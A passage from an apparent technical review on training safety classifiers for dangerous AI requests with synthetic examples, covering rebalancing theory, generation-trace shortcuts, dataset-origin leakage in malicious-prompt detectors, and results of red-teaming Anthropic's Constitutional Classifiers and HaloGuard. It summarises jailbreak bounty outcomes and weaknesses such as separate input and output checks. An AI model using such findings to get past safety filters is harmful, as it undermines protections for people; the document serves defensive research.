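On Phoneme, a speech dataset cut down to about 40 rare examples, the local Gaussians raised the score by more than a third. But the averages cover only the six datasets on which at least one method beat the original data, so they overstate the benefit of rebalancing. On credit card fraud, where the imbalance was natural, duplicating real examples worked better than adding either kind of generated example.

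### How many stand-ins to add

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, explain why adding stand-ins helps in some cases and harms in others. Suppose the developer has n0 benign examples and n1 real dangerous ones, and adds ñ dangerous stand-ins. Let R(θ) be the risk the developer wants to minimise, which is the classifier's average loss with the two classes weighted equally, where θ stands for the classifier's parameters. Training actually minimises

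R(θ) + (π0 − ½) φ(θ) + π̃ ψ(θ).

Here π0 is the benign share of the training set and π̃ is the synthetic share. φ is the average loss on benign inputs minus the average loss on real dangerous inputs, and ψ is the average loss on stand-ins minus the average loss on real dangerous inputs. The middle term is the error from the wrong class weights, and the last term is the error from an imperfect generator.

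With 1,000 benign and 50 dangerous examples, the middle term is 0.452φ and the last term is zero. Adding 950 stand-ins makes the classes equal in size, which removes the middle term but raises the last to 0.475ψ. This is an improvement only if the new error moves the parameters less far from their best values than the old one did.

Whether synthetic examples help depends on how steeply φ and ψ change near the best parameters. If φ has a slope there, imbalance moves the classifier away from those parameters, and synthetic examples can move it back. If φ is flat there, imbalance does no harm to first order, and synthetic examples can only add the generator's error.

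A simple case of the second kind has two classes that are mirror images around zero, a linear score with no constant term, and the square loss. Ma and Zhang simulated this with 2,000 benign and 100 dangerous examples. Adding examples from the true dangerous distribution steadily improved the classifier, but adding synthetic ones from SMOTE or a fitted Gaussian did not, and usually made it worse as more were added. Even a generator with exactly the right shape failed to help, because it was centred on the average of the 100 real examples instead of the true mean.

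When stand-ins can help, adding enough to make the classes equal is usually a reasonable start, but the best number can be very different. In another example, benign inputs have mean (0, 0), real dangerous ones have mean (1, 0), and the stand-ins are too subtle, with mean (0.5, 0). The classifier is again linear with no constant term. The two errors are in opposite directions along the same line, and they cancel if the developer adds four times as many stand-ins as equal classes would require. With 2,000 benign and 100 dangerous examples, that is 7,600 stand-ins instead of 1,900. Making the classes equal leaves an error that more data doesn't remove.

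Whether the generator's error cancels out depends on its direction. If the synthetic examples have mean (1, 1), they are right about the first feature but wrong about an unrelated second one, and using any substantial number of them gives the wrong classifier.

A safety filter also rarely needs equal weights. The same analysis works for any weights, and Ma and Zhang give the number of stand-ins needed to produce them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. With 100,000 benign and 100 dangerous examples, producing the right weights takes about 9,900 stand-ins, a tenth of the number that would make the classes equal in size.

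### Choosing the number by validation

A developer can't calculate the best number because it depends on the slopes of φ and ψ, which are unknown. Ma and Zhang therefore suggest trying several numbers on either side of the one that makes the classes equal. For each number, the developer splits the real data into parts, generates stand-ins from all but one part, trains on the result, and measures the loss on the real examples in the remaining part. The developer repeats this until every part has been held out once, then keeps the number with the lowest average loss. If the developer generates stand-ins before splitting the data, near-copies of the test examples end up in the training set and the loss looks too low.

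They tested this on 50,857 adult hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients. The classifiers used ten measurements, such as heart rate and white blood cell count, to predict death in hospital, sepsis and septic shock. Without stand-ins, the balanced loss exceeded the best that the same kind of classifier could achieve on the test patients by these amounts:

| Outcome | Share of admissions | Excess loss, logistic regression | Excess loss, support vector machine |
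|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 11.4% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Sepsis | 8.0% | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Septic shock | 5.1% | 0.78 | 0.25 |

Four generators, including SMOTE and a method that adds random noise to real cases, could lower these losses, but the best number of synthetic cases varied a lot. Depending on the outcome and the generator, it was below or above the number needed to make the classes equal in size. For predicting death with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between the classes, the best number was often only 40% to 60% of the number needed for equal classes. Choosing the number by validation came within the margin of error of the best number in each case.

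This is good evidence for tuning the number of synthetic examples, but weaker evidence for using them at all. The excess losses without them rise as the outcome gets rarer, as would happen if the classifiers ranked patients well but reported probabilities for the wrong base rate. Elkan's correction, described earlier, fixes that problem without generated data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found this pattern for ovarian tumours.

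Validation also needs real dangerous examples, and the rarest outcome here had 2,585 of them. With only thirty, a measured miss rate of 20% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the differences in miss rate from changing the number of synthetic examples would mostly be noise. Repeating the procedure with different splits reduces the noise from splitting, but not the noise from having only thirty real examples.

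### When stand-ins improve the ranking

If the developer is going to choose the threshold separately, the more important question is whether stand-ins improve the order in which the classifier ranks inputs. Ma and colleagues studied this in June 2026. If the model can represent the likelihood-ratio ordering, training on the original data already aims at the best possible ranking. Stand-ins can't improve that target and can only reduce the variance of the estimate. Roughly, the error falls from

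C√(m/n) to C√(m/(n + ñ)) + Cε,

where n is the number of real examples of both classes, m measures how complex the model is, C is a constant, and ε is the distance between the synthetic and real dangerous distributions.

This trade is often a bad one because a generator that assumes nothing about the shape of the dangerous class may have an ε of order n1^(−1/d). With ten features, 500 dangerous examples and 10,000 examples in all, that is about 0.54, while 1/√n is 0.01. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the constants also matter, but the gap shows how slowly a generator learns compared with a simple classifier. For a large neural network, though, m may be so large relative to n that the reduction in variance outweighs the extra error.

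In their simulations with those numbers, logistic regression did equally well whether it was trained on the original data alone, with duplicated examples or with SMOTE examples. A classifier that first estimated the distribution of each class did worse the more SMOTE examples it received, because it relies on the spread of the dangerous class, which interpolation tends to shrink.

The exception is a model that can't fit the real probabilities well. At a base rate of one in 1,000, inputs with likelihood ratios of 1, 9 and 99 have a 0.1%, 0.9% and 9% chance of being dangerous. A model with limited flexibility may give them all much the same score, because doing so adds little to its training loss. In balanced data, the probabilities are 50%, 90% and 99%, and the model can learn to tell the inputs apart much more easily. Balancing can then improve how the model ranks inputs, which changing the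 threshold can't do.

Ma and colleagues found that, for a small neural network and a rare class of 5%, extra examples from the true distribution gave large and lasting gains in AUROC. SMOTE also helped, but its benefit peaked at a moderate number of synthetic examples and then declined. Duplicating the real examples helped in much the same way, so most of the gain from SMOTE probably came from the change in class weights. A developer can often change those weights just by counting each dangerous example more heavily in training.

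### Correcting the generator's error

One way to reduce the generator's error is to measure it on the benign class, where there is plenty of real data. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, set aside about as many benign examples as there are dangerous ones and run the same generator on them. They then compare the classifier's average loss on these benign stand-ins with its loss on the remaining real benign examples. Finally, they add the difference to the loss on the dangerous stand-ins:

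corrected loss = loss on dangerous stand-ins + (loss on real benign − loss on benign stand-ins).

The method's main assumption is that the generator's error in the loss is nearly the same in both classes, for every classifier that training might choose. If the generator makes benign inputs look too easy to classify, for instance, it must make dangerous inputs look too easy by about the same amount. The synthetic examples don't have to be good. If the two classes are mirror images and the generator pulls both means towards zero by the same factor, the correction is exact for logistic regression without a constant term, however strong the pull is.

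Lyu and colleagues tested the correction on 9,012 heart ultrasound images, 1,246 of which showed severely weakened hearts. A neural network turned each image into a set of 512 numbers, and SMOTE interpolated between these sets. The correction did not help with ordinary SMOTE. The balanced loss was 0.5705 without the correction and 0.5724 with it, and the corrected version had the lower loss in only 7 of 20 runs.

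They then distorted the stand-ins by pulling them towards the centre of their class. The correction lowered the loss by 0.0097 when distances from the centre shrank by 20%, and by 0.0191 when they shrank by 80%. It lowered the loss in all 20 runs at every level of distortion. But they applied the same distortion to both classes, which is the situation the assumption describes. With the correction, the most distorted stand-ins gave a loss of 0.5629, lower than undistorted SMOTE without it, so the correction must have done something besides undo the distortion.

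The assumption is hard to believe for dangerous text. A language model may write harmless homework questions fluently but refuse to write requests for a pathogen, or tone them down. Real attackers also disguise their requests, while ordinary users have no reason to. The error measured on homework questions is therefore a poor guide to the error on attacks, and adding that error as a correction could make the filter worse.

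### Where new information can come from

None of these methods gets around the shortage of real examples. Let P be the unknown dangerous distribution, E the real examples and S the stand-ins. If the generator sees only E, then S depends on P only through E, and a basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

I(P; S) ≤ I(P; E),

where I(P; S) measures how much S reveals about P. SMOTE, a fitted Gaussian and a diffusion model trained from scratch on thirty examples are all subject to this limit.

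Synthetic examples can still be useful, because a classifier may not learn everything it could from the real ones. A generator can also build in an assumption about the data, which helps a lot if it is true. SMOTE assumes that whatever lies between two similar dangerous inputs is dangerous too, and nobody has checked this for most data.

Benign examples can supply some information about the dangerous class if the two classes share structure. For example, if both vary in the same way around their means, a generator can estimate the dangerous class's covariance from benign data. Ma and Zhang point out that even then, the total number of real examples limits the generator's accuracy.

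Training the generator on other data, D, loosens this limit, because S can then contain as much information about P as E and D together. If the real examples lack a rare kind of attack, interpolating between them is very unlikely to produce it, but a language model might if its training data described that attack.

The benefit of synthetic examples depends on the text the generator was trained on. Textbooks and news reports may describe which substances are dangerous without including the wording people use to request them. A language model is therefore more likely to get the topics of dangerous requests right than their wording or how common each kind is. If the classifier is itself a fine-tuned language model trained on similar text, it may already contain most of the information the generator could add. Training on the synthetic examples then mainly helps it use the relevant parts of that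 information.

### Learning from benign data alone

With no real dangerous examples, a developer can still train a classifier to separate benign inputs from artificial ones. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, work out what such a classifier learns. Let p0 be the benign density and r the density of a reference distribution that the developer chooses. The training set consists of a share s of benign examples and a share 1 − s of samples from r, labelled as dangerous. The probability that an input x in this set is benign is

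s·p0(x) / (s·p0(x) + (1 − s)·r(x)).

This is below one half exactly when p0(x)/r(x) < ρ, where ρ = (1 − s)/s. The best classifier therefore flags inputs whose benign density relative to the reference is below ρ. The inputs it lets through form a level set of that relative density. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a classifier's error rate on this artificial task approaches the lowest possible value exactly when the set of inputs it lets through approaches this level set.

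The mathematics is the same as for any other stand-in, with r in place of q1, so the choice of reference determines where the boundary goes. The table shows this for benign inputs from N(0,1) and s = ½. The real dangerous inputs follow N(3,1), but the developer doesn't know that.

| Reference distribution | Filter flags | Real miss rate | Real false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | More than 2.04 from zero | 16.8% | 4.2% |
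| Uniform from −100 to 100 | More than 2.96 from zero | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| N(3,1) | Above 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| N(−3,1) | Below −1.5 | Almost 100% | 6.7% |

With the first two references, one filter misses almost three times as many dangerous inputs as the other, even though the references look like the same neutral choice. Adjusting s would make these two filters agree, since both measure distance from zero, but no value of s would fix the last filter, because it checks the wrong side.

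What counts as unusual can depend on the scale on which a reference distribution is uniform, and the data don't determine which scale is right. Steinwart and colleagues note that many standard methods of anomaly detection implicitly use a uniform reference. Suppose that the lengths of benign messages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 words. The shortest messages are the most normal relative to a uniform distribution of length, but they are anomalies relative to a uniform distribution of the logarithm of length, which makes 100 words the most normal length.

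A uniform reference is nearly useless for text. There are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters made of letters and spaces, and almost all are gibberish, so the filter would learn to tell language from noise. Even a dangerous request that made up only a trillionth of benign traffic would be about 10^131 times as common in that traffic as under the uniform reference, so the filter would let it through.

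A much better reference may be available to a developer who runs a service. The method doesn't need a formula for r, only samples from it, and those could be unlabelled real traffic. If a share b of that traffic is dangerous, then

r(x)/p0(x) = (1 − b) + b·p1(x)/p0(x),

which rises with the likelihood ratio. A classifier that separates known benign inputs from unlabelled traffic would therefore rank inputs correctly, though nobody had identified a single dangerous one. But at a base rate of one in 1,000, an input that is 100 times as common in the dangerous class raises this ratio only from about 1 to 1.1. Detecting that takes a great deal of data, and any harmless difference between the known benign inputs and the traffic could drown it out. The method also can't help with threats that have not appeared yet.

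Separating benign data from a reference lets the developer compare detectors without any real anomalies. The developer adds the share of benign inputs flagged, weighted by s, to the share of reference samples let through, weighted by 1 − s. The sum shows how closely each detector matches the chosen level set. It doesn't indicate the real miss rate unless the reference resembles real anomalies.

### Virtual outliers and written outliers

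Two kinds of reference data, virtual outliers and written outliers, are more practical for modern classifiers. To make virtual outliers, the developer fits a Gaussian to a neural network's numerical representations of the benign inputs, samples from it, and keeps the samples that fall in its low-density regions. These samples are lists of numbers with no corresponding text or image. To make written outliers, the developer asks a language model for inputs that differ from the benign ones in a specified way.

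Virtual outliers surround the benign data on all sides, so the classifier learns to flag whatever is far from the centre. Written outliers lie only in the directions that the description suggests. A simplified example shows how this difference affects the miss rate. Suppose that benign inputs have d independent features, each following N(0,1), and that real dangerous inputs follow the same distribution shifted by 3 in one direction. The written outliers are also shifted, but possibly in a different direction. One filter is trained on virtual outliers and the other on written outliers, both with unlimited samples, and the developer sets each threshold so that 6.7% of benign inputs raise a false alarm.

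| Outliers used in training | Real miss rate |
|---|---|
| Virtual, 1 feature | 12% |
| Virtual, 10 features | About 46% |
| Virtual, 100 features | About 81% |
| Written, in the right direction | 6.7% |
| Written, 30 degrees off | 14% |
| Written, 60 degrees off | 50% |
| Written, 90 degrees off | 93% |

Virtual outliers work well when there are few features. With 100, ordinary variation in the 99 irrelevant features hides the shift in the one that matters. The miss rate for written outliers depends only on how inaccurate the description is, not on the number of features. With 100 features, written outliers do better than virtual ones if their direction is within about 78 degrees of the right one, so even a rough description of the danger may be better than none.

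Written outliers lose their advantage over virtual ones when nobody has described the danger. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are close to 90 degrees apart, so written outliers for one danger do almost nothing to help detect an unrelated one. Virtual outliers offer weak protection in every direction. A developer who expects unforeseen attacks could mix the two kinds, but the filter would then be somewhat less sensitive to the dangers that the description covers.

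Virtual outliers also depend on the network that produces the representation. If the network gives a disguised attack and an ordinary question nearly the same representation, no choice of virtual outliers can separate them. Written outliers can be used to retrain the network, and people can read them and remove the harmless ones. But a written outlier may be dangerous to keep. And since people wrote the benign examples and a machine wrote the outliers, the classifier may learn to flag signs of machine writing instead of danger.

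## Classifiers that learn the marks of generated data

If a language model writes most of the dangerous examples and people write most of the benign ones, a classifier can separate the two by finding a generation trace, without learning anything about danger. A generation trace is any mark of generated data, such as unusually tidy punctuation in text or a pattern in the fine texture of an image. A classifier that relies on the trace does very well on its training data, but it tends to let real attackers' requests through because they don't have the trace.

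### What a trace adds to the score

Let r be the synthetic share of the benign training examples and s the real share of the dangerous ones. Suppose the trace is perfect, so that it appears in every generated example and in no real one. A share 1 − s of the dangerous examples then have it, and a share r of the benign ones. Finding the trace in an input therefore adds

log((1 − s)/r)

to the log-odds that the input is dangerous, and not finding it adds

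log(s/(1 − r)).

Both terms are zero when r = 1 − s, which means that generated examples are equally common in the two classes.

If 5% of the dangerous examples and all of the benign ones are real, the trace proves danger, because no benign example has it. Its absence adds log(0.05), or −3.0, to the log-odds of danger, which divides the odds by 20. Requests that people write lack the trace, so they all get this reduction, including the dangerous ones.

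The table shows the effect in the earlier example, where benign inputs come from N(0,1), dangerous ones come from N(3,1), the classes are equally large and both errors are equally bad. In every row, 5% of the dangerous training examples are real.

| Synthetic share of benign examples | Added if trace is present | Added if trace is absent | Filter flags real inputs above | Real miss rate | Real false-alarm rate |
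|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Danger is certain | −3.0 | 2.50 | 30.8% | 0.6% |
| 50% | +0.6 | −2.3 | 2.27 | 23.2% | 1.2% |
| 90% | +0.05 | −0.7 | 1.73 | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

In the first row, a test with the same mix of examples as the training data would give a miss rate of only 1.5%, because 95% of the dangerous test inputs have the trace and the filter catches all of those. In the second row, generating half of the benign examples helps little. Real examples are still ten times as common in the benign class as in the dangerous one, so looking real is still strong evidence that an input is harmless.

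The reduction is the same for every real input, so it doesn't change their order. A developer who sets the threshold on real benign inputs, as described earlier, moves the boundary back to 1.5. But the generated dangerous examples may have contributed nothing. With a perfect trace, a flexible classifier can in effect learn separate rules for generated and real inputs, and the only dangerous examples that shape the rule for real inputs are the 5% that are real.

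With no real dangerous examples, s is zero and the absence of the trace adds log(0), or minus infinity. The classifier then treats every real input as benign at any threshold. Adding generated benign examples doesn't fix this unless they replace all the real benign ones.

Actual traces are probably imperfect, which makes the penalty finite but less uniform. Suppose all the dangerous examples are generated, all the benign ones are real, and a certain phrase appears in 60% of generated texts and 5% of real ones. Its presence adds 2.5 to the log-odds that an input is dangerous, and its absence subtracts 0.9. With ten independent phrases like this one, a real input loses 7.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 because writers differ in how many of the phrases they use. This variation changes how inputs rank, so moving the threshold only partly repairs the damage. Relying on these phrases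 also causes false alarms for people who draft harmless messages with a language model.

### An image classifier that sorted by origin

This imbalance is hard to avoid in class-incremental learning, in which an image classifier learns new classes in stages and often can't keep photographs of the old ones because of privacy or storage limits. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) describes an attempt to replace the old photographs with generated pictures. A vision-language model described each photograph's object, colours, pose and background, and the image generator Qwen-Image later produced new pictures from the descriptions. The classifier therefore learned the old classes only from generated pictures and the new ones from real photographs.

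In one experiment, a classifier learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs, in ten stages. With generated pictures of the old classes, its accuracy on all the classes seen so far averaged 33.27% over the stages. The average was 24.72% with no pictures of the old classes and 70.45% with all the real photographs. The generated pictures therefore recovered less than a fifth of the accuracy lost without the real photographs.

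The errors suggest that the generated pictures had the right content. When the researchers gave the classifier the stage that an image's class came from, it usually picked the right class within that stage. Without this information, it assigned most photographs of old classes to classes from the newest stage, the only one for which it had real photographs. It had learned what the old classes looked like, but gave more weight to whether an image was real.

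The training data behind the 33.27% apparently already included both generated pictures and photographs of the new classes. According to the formula, this wasn't enough because the old classes, which correspond to the dangerous class here, had no real examples. Looking real therefore still proved that an image belonged to a new class.

A newer generator didn't help either. Accuracy was 32.65% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is several years older than Qwen-Image. Using one generator for half of the classes and the other for the rest raised accuracy to about 39%, presumably because the traces were then less uniform.

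The researchers improved accuracy much more by changing the classifier's internal features. They compared photographs and generated pictures of the same new classes, found the directions in which the two differed, and shrank the features of all images along those directions. Together with two smaller corrections, this raised accuracy to 69.73%, almost as high as with real photographs. Most of the original loss of accuracy therefore came from traces of generation rather than missing content.

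Removing the directions completely gave an accuracy of 56.92%, much worse than shrinking them by 80%. Some of the information that distinguishes the classes evidently lies in the same directions as the traces. The method also assumes that the generator leaves the same traces in every class. A developer of a safety filter could measure the traces on benign inputs, where real examples are plentiful, but the assumption would fail if the language model softened its wording only when writing dangerous requests.

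### Prompts that reveal their dataset

An example's origin can reveal its label even when none of the data is synthetic. Safety datasets also differ in topic, length and formatting, and many contain only one class. For example, safety researchers use emails from the energy company Enron as harmless text, and a classifier can label them correctly by recognising Enron emails, without having learned to detect attacks.

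Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters for filters that detect malicious prompts. Fomin used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. The main classifier was linear and took the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as input.

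The classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which puts prompts from every dataset into both the training and the test data. Fomin then trained it on all the datasets except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC over all these predictions was 0.912, so the chance that a malicious prompt scores below a benign one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For classifiers built on three other language models, AUROC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

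The loss varied greatly between datasets. When one dataset was left out of training, accuracy on it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, while for another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. With HarmBench, a standard safety test, left out, the classifier caught just 43% of its harmful requests at the usual threshold. Results on a set of attacks on AI agents didn't carry over between language models either. The classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks when it used Llama's activations, and none when it used those of a small Qwen model.

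Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations, and 96.6% of the time after a sparse autoencoder had broken them down into a larger number of more interpretable features. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. The activations therefore contained the information a classifier would need to take a shortcut.

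It is harder to tell whether the malicious-prompt classifier relied on this shortcut. Fomin found that 14 of the 50 interpretable features with the largest weights lost at least half of their weight, or changed sign, when one particular dataset was missing from training. But deleting those 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Part of it may be due to a lack of coverage, since a new dataset can contain kinds of attack that the others lack. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on a group of five datasets with a substantial share of each class, where the source does not determine the label.

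None of seven standard remedies came close to closing the gap. They included reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and training the model not to encode which dataset a prompt came from. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The worst, deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset, lowered it by 1.75 points. This deletion raised accuracy on one dataset by 21.4 points but lowered it on another by 34.4, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. As in the image study, the directions that reveal an example's origin also seem to carry some of the information the classifier needs.

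Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so better settings may exist. The image researchers also had an easier problem, because they had real and generated pictures of the same classes and could see what generation alone had changed. Fomin's datasets differ in both origin and content, and most have no counterpart with the same content from another source.

A developer who uses several generators can apply Fomin's test by leaving out all the data from one of them. A large fall in accuracy would be a warning sign, but a small one wouldn't rule out traces that all the generators share.

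### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The fullest public account of a filter trained on synthetic dangerous examples is of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Like the company's biology filter, they start from a written constitution. Sharma and colleagues published an example constitution for chemical weapons. Its section on what to block covers acquiring, producing and deploying the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls.

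The part on what to allow is longer. It includes everyday chemistry, harmless topics such as gardening, and crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting, which this filter isn't supposed to catch. Some of the allowed topics share wording with the blocked ones, such as scaling up agricultural production and developing a release system for a computer program.

A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests then writes queries on all these topics, and both harmful and harmless answers to each query. A second model removes any refusals. To vary the examples, the pipeline translates them, paraphrases them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. For the first prototype, a model also generated new attacks. The team left these attacks out of a later filter for chemical weapons because the supposedly benign examples were too close to the blocked topics,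 which made the labels unreliable.

The finished training set also contains benign queries from outside contractors. In the formula, s was zero or close to it, and r was between zero and one. If the traces had perfectly distinguished generated text from human text, the filter would have learned to treat anything a person wrote as harmless.

The design makes this less likely in two ways. Many benign examples came from the same generator as the dangerous ones, so traces of that generator are weaker evidence of danger. The system also has separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. The output classifier processes machine-written text in use as well as in training, so general signs of machine writing can't mislead it much.

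One experiment comes close to testing the effect of r. Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the benign examples generated from the constitution, but kept a fixed pool of other benign data. Including the generated examples improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. They think these examples help the classifier learn where the boundary is. A trace may also have contributed, since without the examples, generated text was much more typical of the dangerous class. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because removing the examples also changed the benign topics. Replacing them with human-written examples on the same topics would have separated the two.

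Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds partly using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. They looked for the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate on longer conversations, with looser limits on two other sets of prompts. Setting thresholds on real benign inputs cancels any penalty that applies equally to all real inputs.

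### What attackers and real traffic revealed

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that blocked information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and could earn up to $15,000. None of them found the universal jailbreak they were looking for, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

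But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, and a filter that refuses that much would stop many attacks whatever it had learned. An improved version is better evidence because it refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped an even larger share of a sample of the same attacks, although the attackers had not had a chance to adapt to it.

To reduce refusals, the team greatly expanded the list of allowed topics, reset the thresholds and used more varied rewriting. In early experiments, they also found that they could add topics that one version wrongly refused to the list and retrain. Developers can thus use real benign inputs to find out which synthetic ones are missing. Nothing comparable exists for dangerous inputs that a filter lets through, because nobody notices most of them.

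The published refusal rates measure somewhat different things:

| System | Content it blocks | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused | 44% |
| Improved version | The same | Share of production traffic refused | 1.74% |
| Narrower version | Chemical weapons | Extra refusals in 5,000 conversations | 0.38% |
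| 2026 system | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Share of traffic flagged in one month | 0.05% |

A classifier with a low average false alarm rate can still raise many false alarms near the boundary. The filter for chemical weapons wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. It blocked an extra 3.4% of real conversations about chemistry, about nine times the figure for ordinary traffic. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to a limited understanding of the subject.

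In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues opened a version of the system to the public for a week. The 339 participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Later tests revealed further weaknesses, which arose largely because one classifier checked only the input and the other only the output.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up by a team including Sharma and colleagues, describes a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. To save computing power, a much lighter classifier, a linear probe on the answering model's internal activations, screens all the traffic first. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system then combines both scores.

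Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The previous design had 13 in 695,000 attempts. The difference is promising, but a single event is weak evidence. If the new system were no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. When the results came out in early 2026, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the new system.

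The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic without blocking it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) presents this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the older figure came from a filter for chemical weapons only, and it amounts to about 19 conversations out of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The paper also reports a rate of 0.073% for a recent version of the previous design. By that comparison, the new design reduced refusals by about a third, and most of the apparent drop has other causes.

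A low refusal rate on real traffic is also weak evidence that a classifier hasn't learned the marks of generated data. A filter that recognised only machine-written requests would refuse almost no real traffic, but it would miss attacks written by people. Evidence that the classifier catches human attackers rules this out. The 2026 team tested its classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. Since people wrote both the attacks and the benign requests, the probe can't have relied mainly on signs of machine writing.

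This suggests that traces of generation don't necessarily ruin a filter, even when nearly all of its dangerous examples are synthetic. It doesn't show how much the traces hurt this filter, because nobody trained a comparable one on real dangerous requests. The team suggests that training data more like production traffic could improve the classifiers.

### Generating both classes in pairs

The most reliable way to make r equal 1 − s is to generate both classes in the same way. *HaloGuard 1.0* takes this further than Anthropic's published method by using a single call to a language model to produce both a dangerous request and a harmless counterpart. The harmless request has a legitimate purpose from a fixed list of nine, such as history, journalism, law or medicine. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with one about how investigators detect it.

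Both twins also imitate the style of an existing prompt, called an anchor. The developers collected anchors from real conversations and from the training parts of public safety datasets. The new prompts copy the anchor's length, tone and everyday wording, so they look less like typical machine output. Pairing already makes traces of generation useless for telling the classes apart. Anchoring addresses a separate problem by making the generated prompts more like those the filter will receive in use.

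Anchoring takes some effort because language models tend to revert to their own style. The models tended to write longer prompts than the developers requested, so the developers compensated by asking for shorter ones. The developers also had some prompts rewritten to sound more human. The pipeline adds disguises, such as role play or claims of authority, to prompts in both classes so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat a disguise as a sign of danger.

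Pairing can't remove traces that appear in only one class. The nine legitimate purposes may leave such a trace: if harmless requests usually sound as if a historian or a journalist wrote them, the filter may learn to treat that tone as a sign that a request is harmless. Refusals can leave one too, because models refuse to write dangerous text far more often than harmless text. If the refusals stay in the data, their wording becomes associated with one label. HaloGuard's developers noticed this problem when a refusal in Swahili got past a check that covered only English phrases. They now compare each translation with a set of typical refusals in several languages and discard close matches.

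Refusals can also force a developer to use a different generator for one class. When Górski and colleagues tried to generate prompts about self-harm for their Polish filter, the provider's safety system blocked all but 14 of 200 requests. They instead built these prompts from templates that combined lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts. All their synthetic prompts were also commands, such as "write how to", whereas most of their other training texts were statements. Attackers do give chatbots commands, but so do many harmless users. A filter trained on such data could learn to treat templates or commands as signs of danger, though Górski and colleagues did not test for this.

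It is unclear how much pairing and anchoring help. The smaller HaloGuard model has an average F1 score of 90.9 on seven safety tests, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open filter. But *HaloGuard 1.0* reports no experiment that removes only the pairs or only the anchors. The larger model's biggest leads, of 8.9 and 7.3 points, are on ToxicChat and WildGuard, two tests that also supplied anchors. The developers used only the training parts of the public tests, but training on prompts in the style of a test probably still helps a filter do well on it.

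The best evidence for treating both classes alike comes from an early version of HaloGuard, for which the developers translated only the dangerous prompts into other languages. Non-Latin script almost perfectly predicted the dangerous label, so the filter learned to classify text in those scripts as dangerous. It labeled the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" unsafe with near certainty. The developers then translated the harmless counterparts as well.

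This only partly solved the problem. In the developers' multilingual test, the smaller model still flagged 22.5% of safe prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indian languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the two higher rates to a shortage of dangerous examples in those languages. Its data don't support this, because dangerous prompts make up 28.7% of the Indian-language data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A shortage of dangerous examples should also cause misses more than false alarms.

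One possible cause is that the pipeline treats the two classes slightly differently. Translation models refuse between 5% and 20% of the dangerous prompts in a typical language. An extra check, applied only to dangerous prompts, then removes translations that have lost their intent. In a trial with Amharic, the check rejected 29 of 30 dangerous translations that were accurate, and the developers switched it off for some African languages. Steps like these can make the surviving dangerous prompts differ from the harmless ones in ways unrelated to danger, even when every prompt started as half of a pair.

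## Making synthetic and real data look alike to the model

Pairing and anchoring change the training data. Distribution alignment instead trains the model to represent synthetic and real inputs in the same way, so what it learns from labelled synthetic examples should carry over to real traffic. This suits safety filters because the real inputs don't need labels, and any running service has plenty of unlabelled traffic. But alignment can also ruin a working classifier, and the developer may never discover this without real labels.

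### How alignment works

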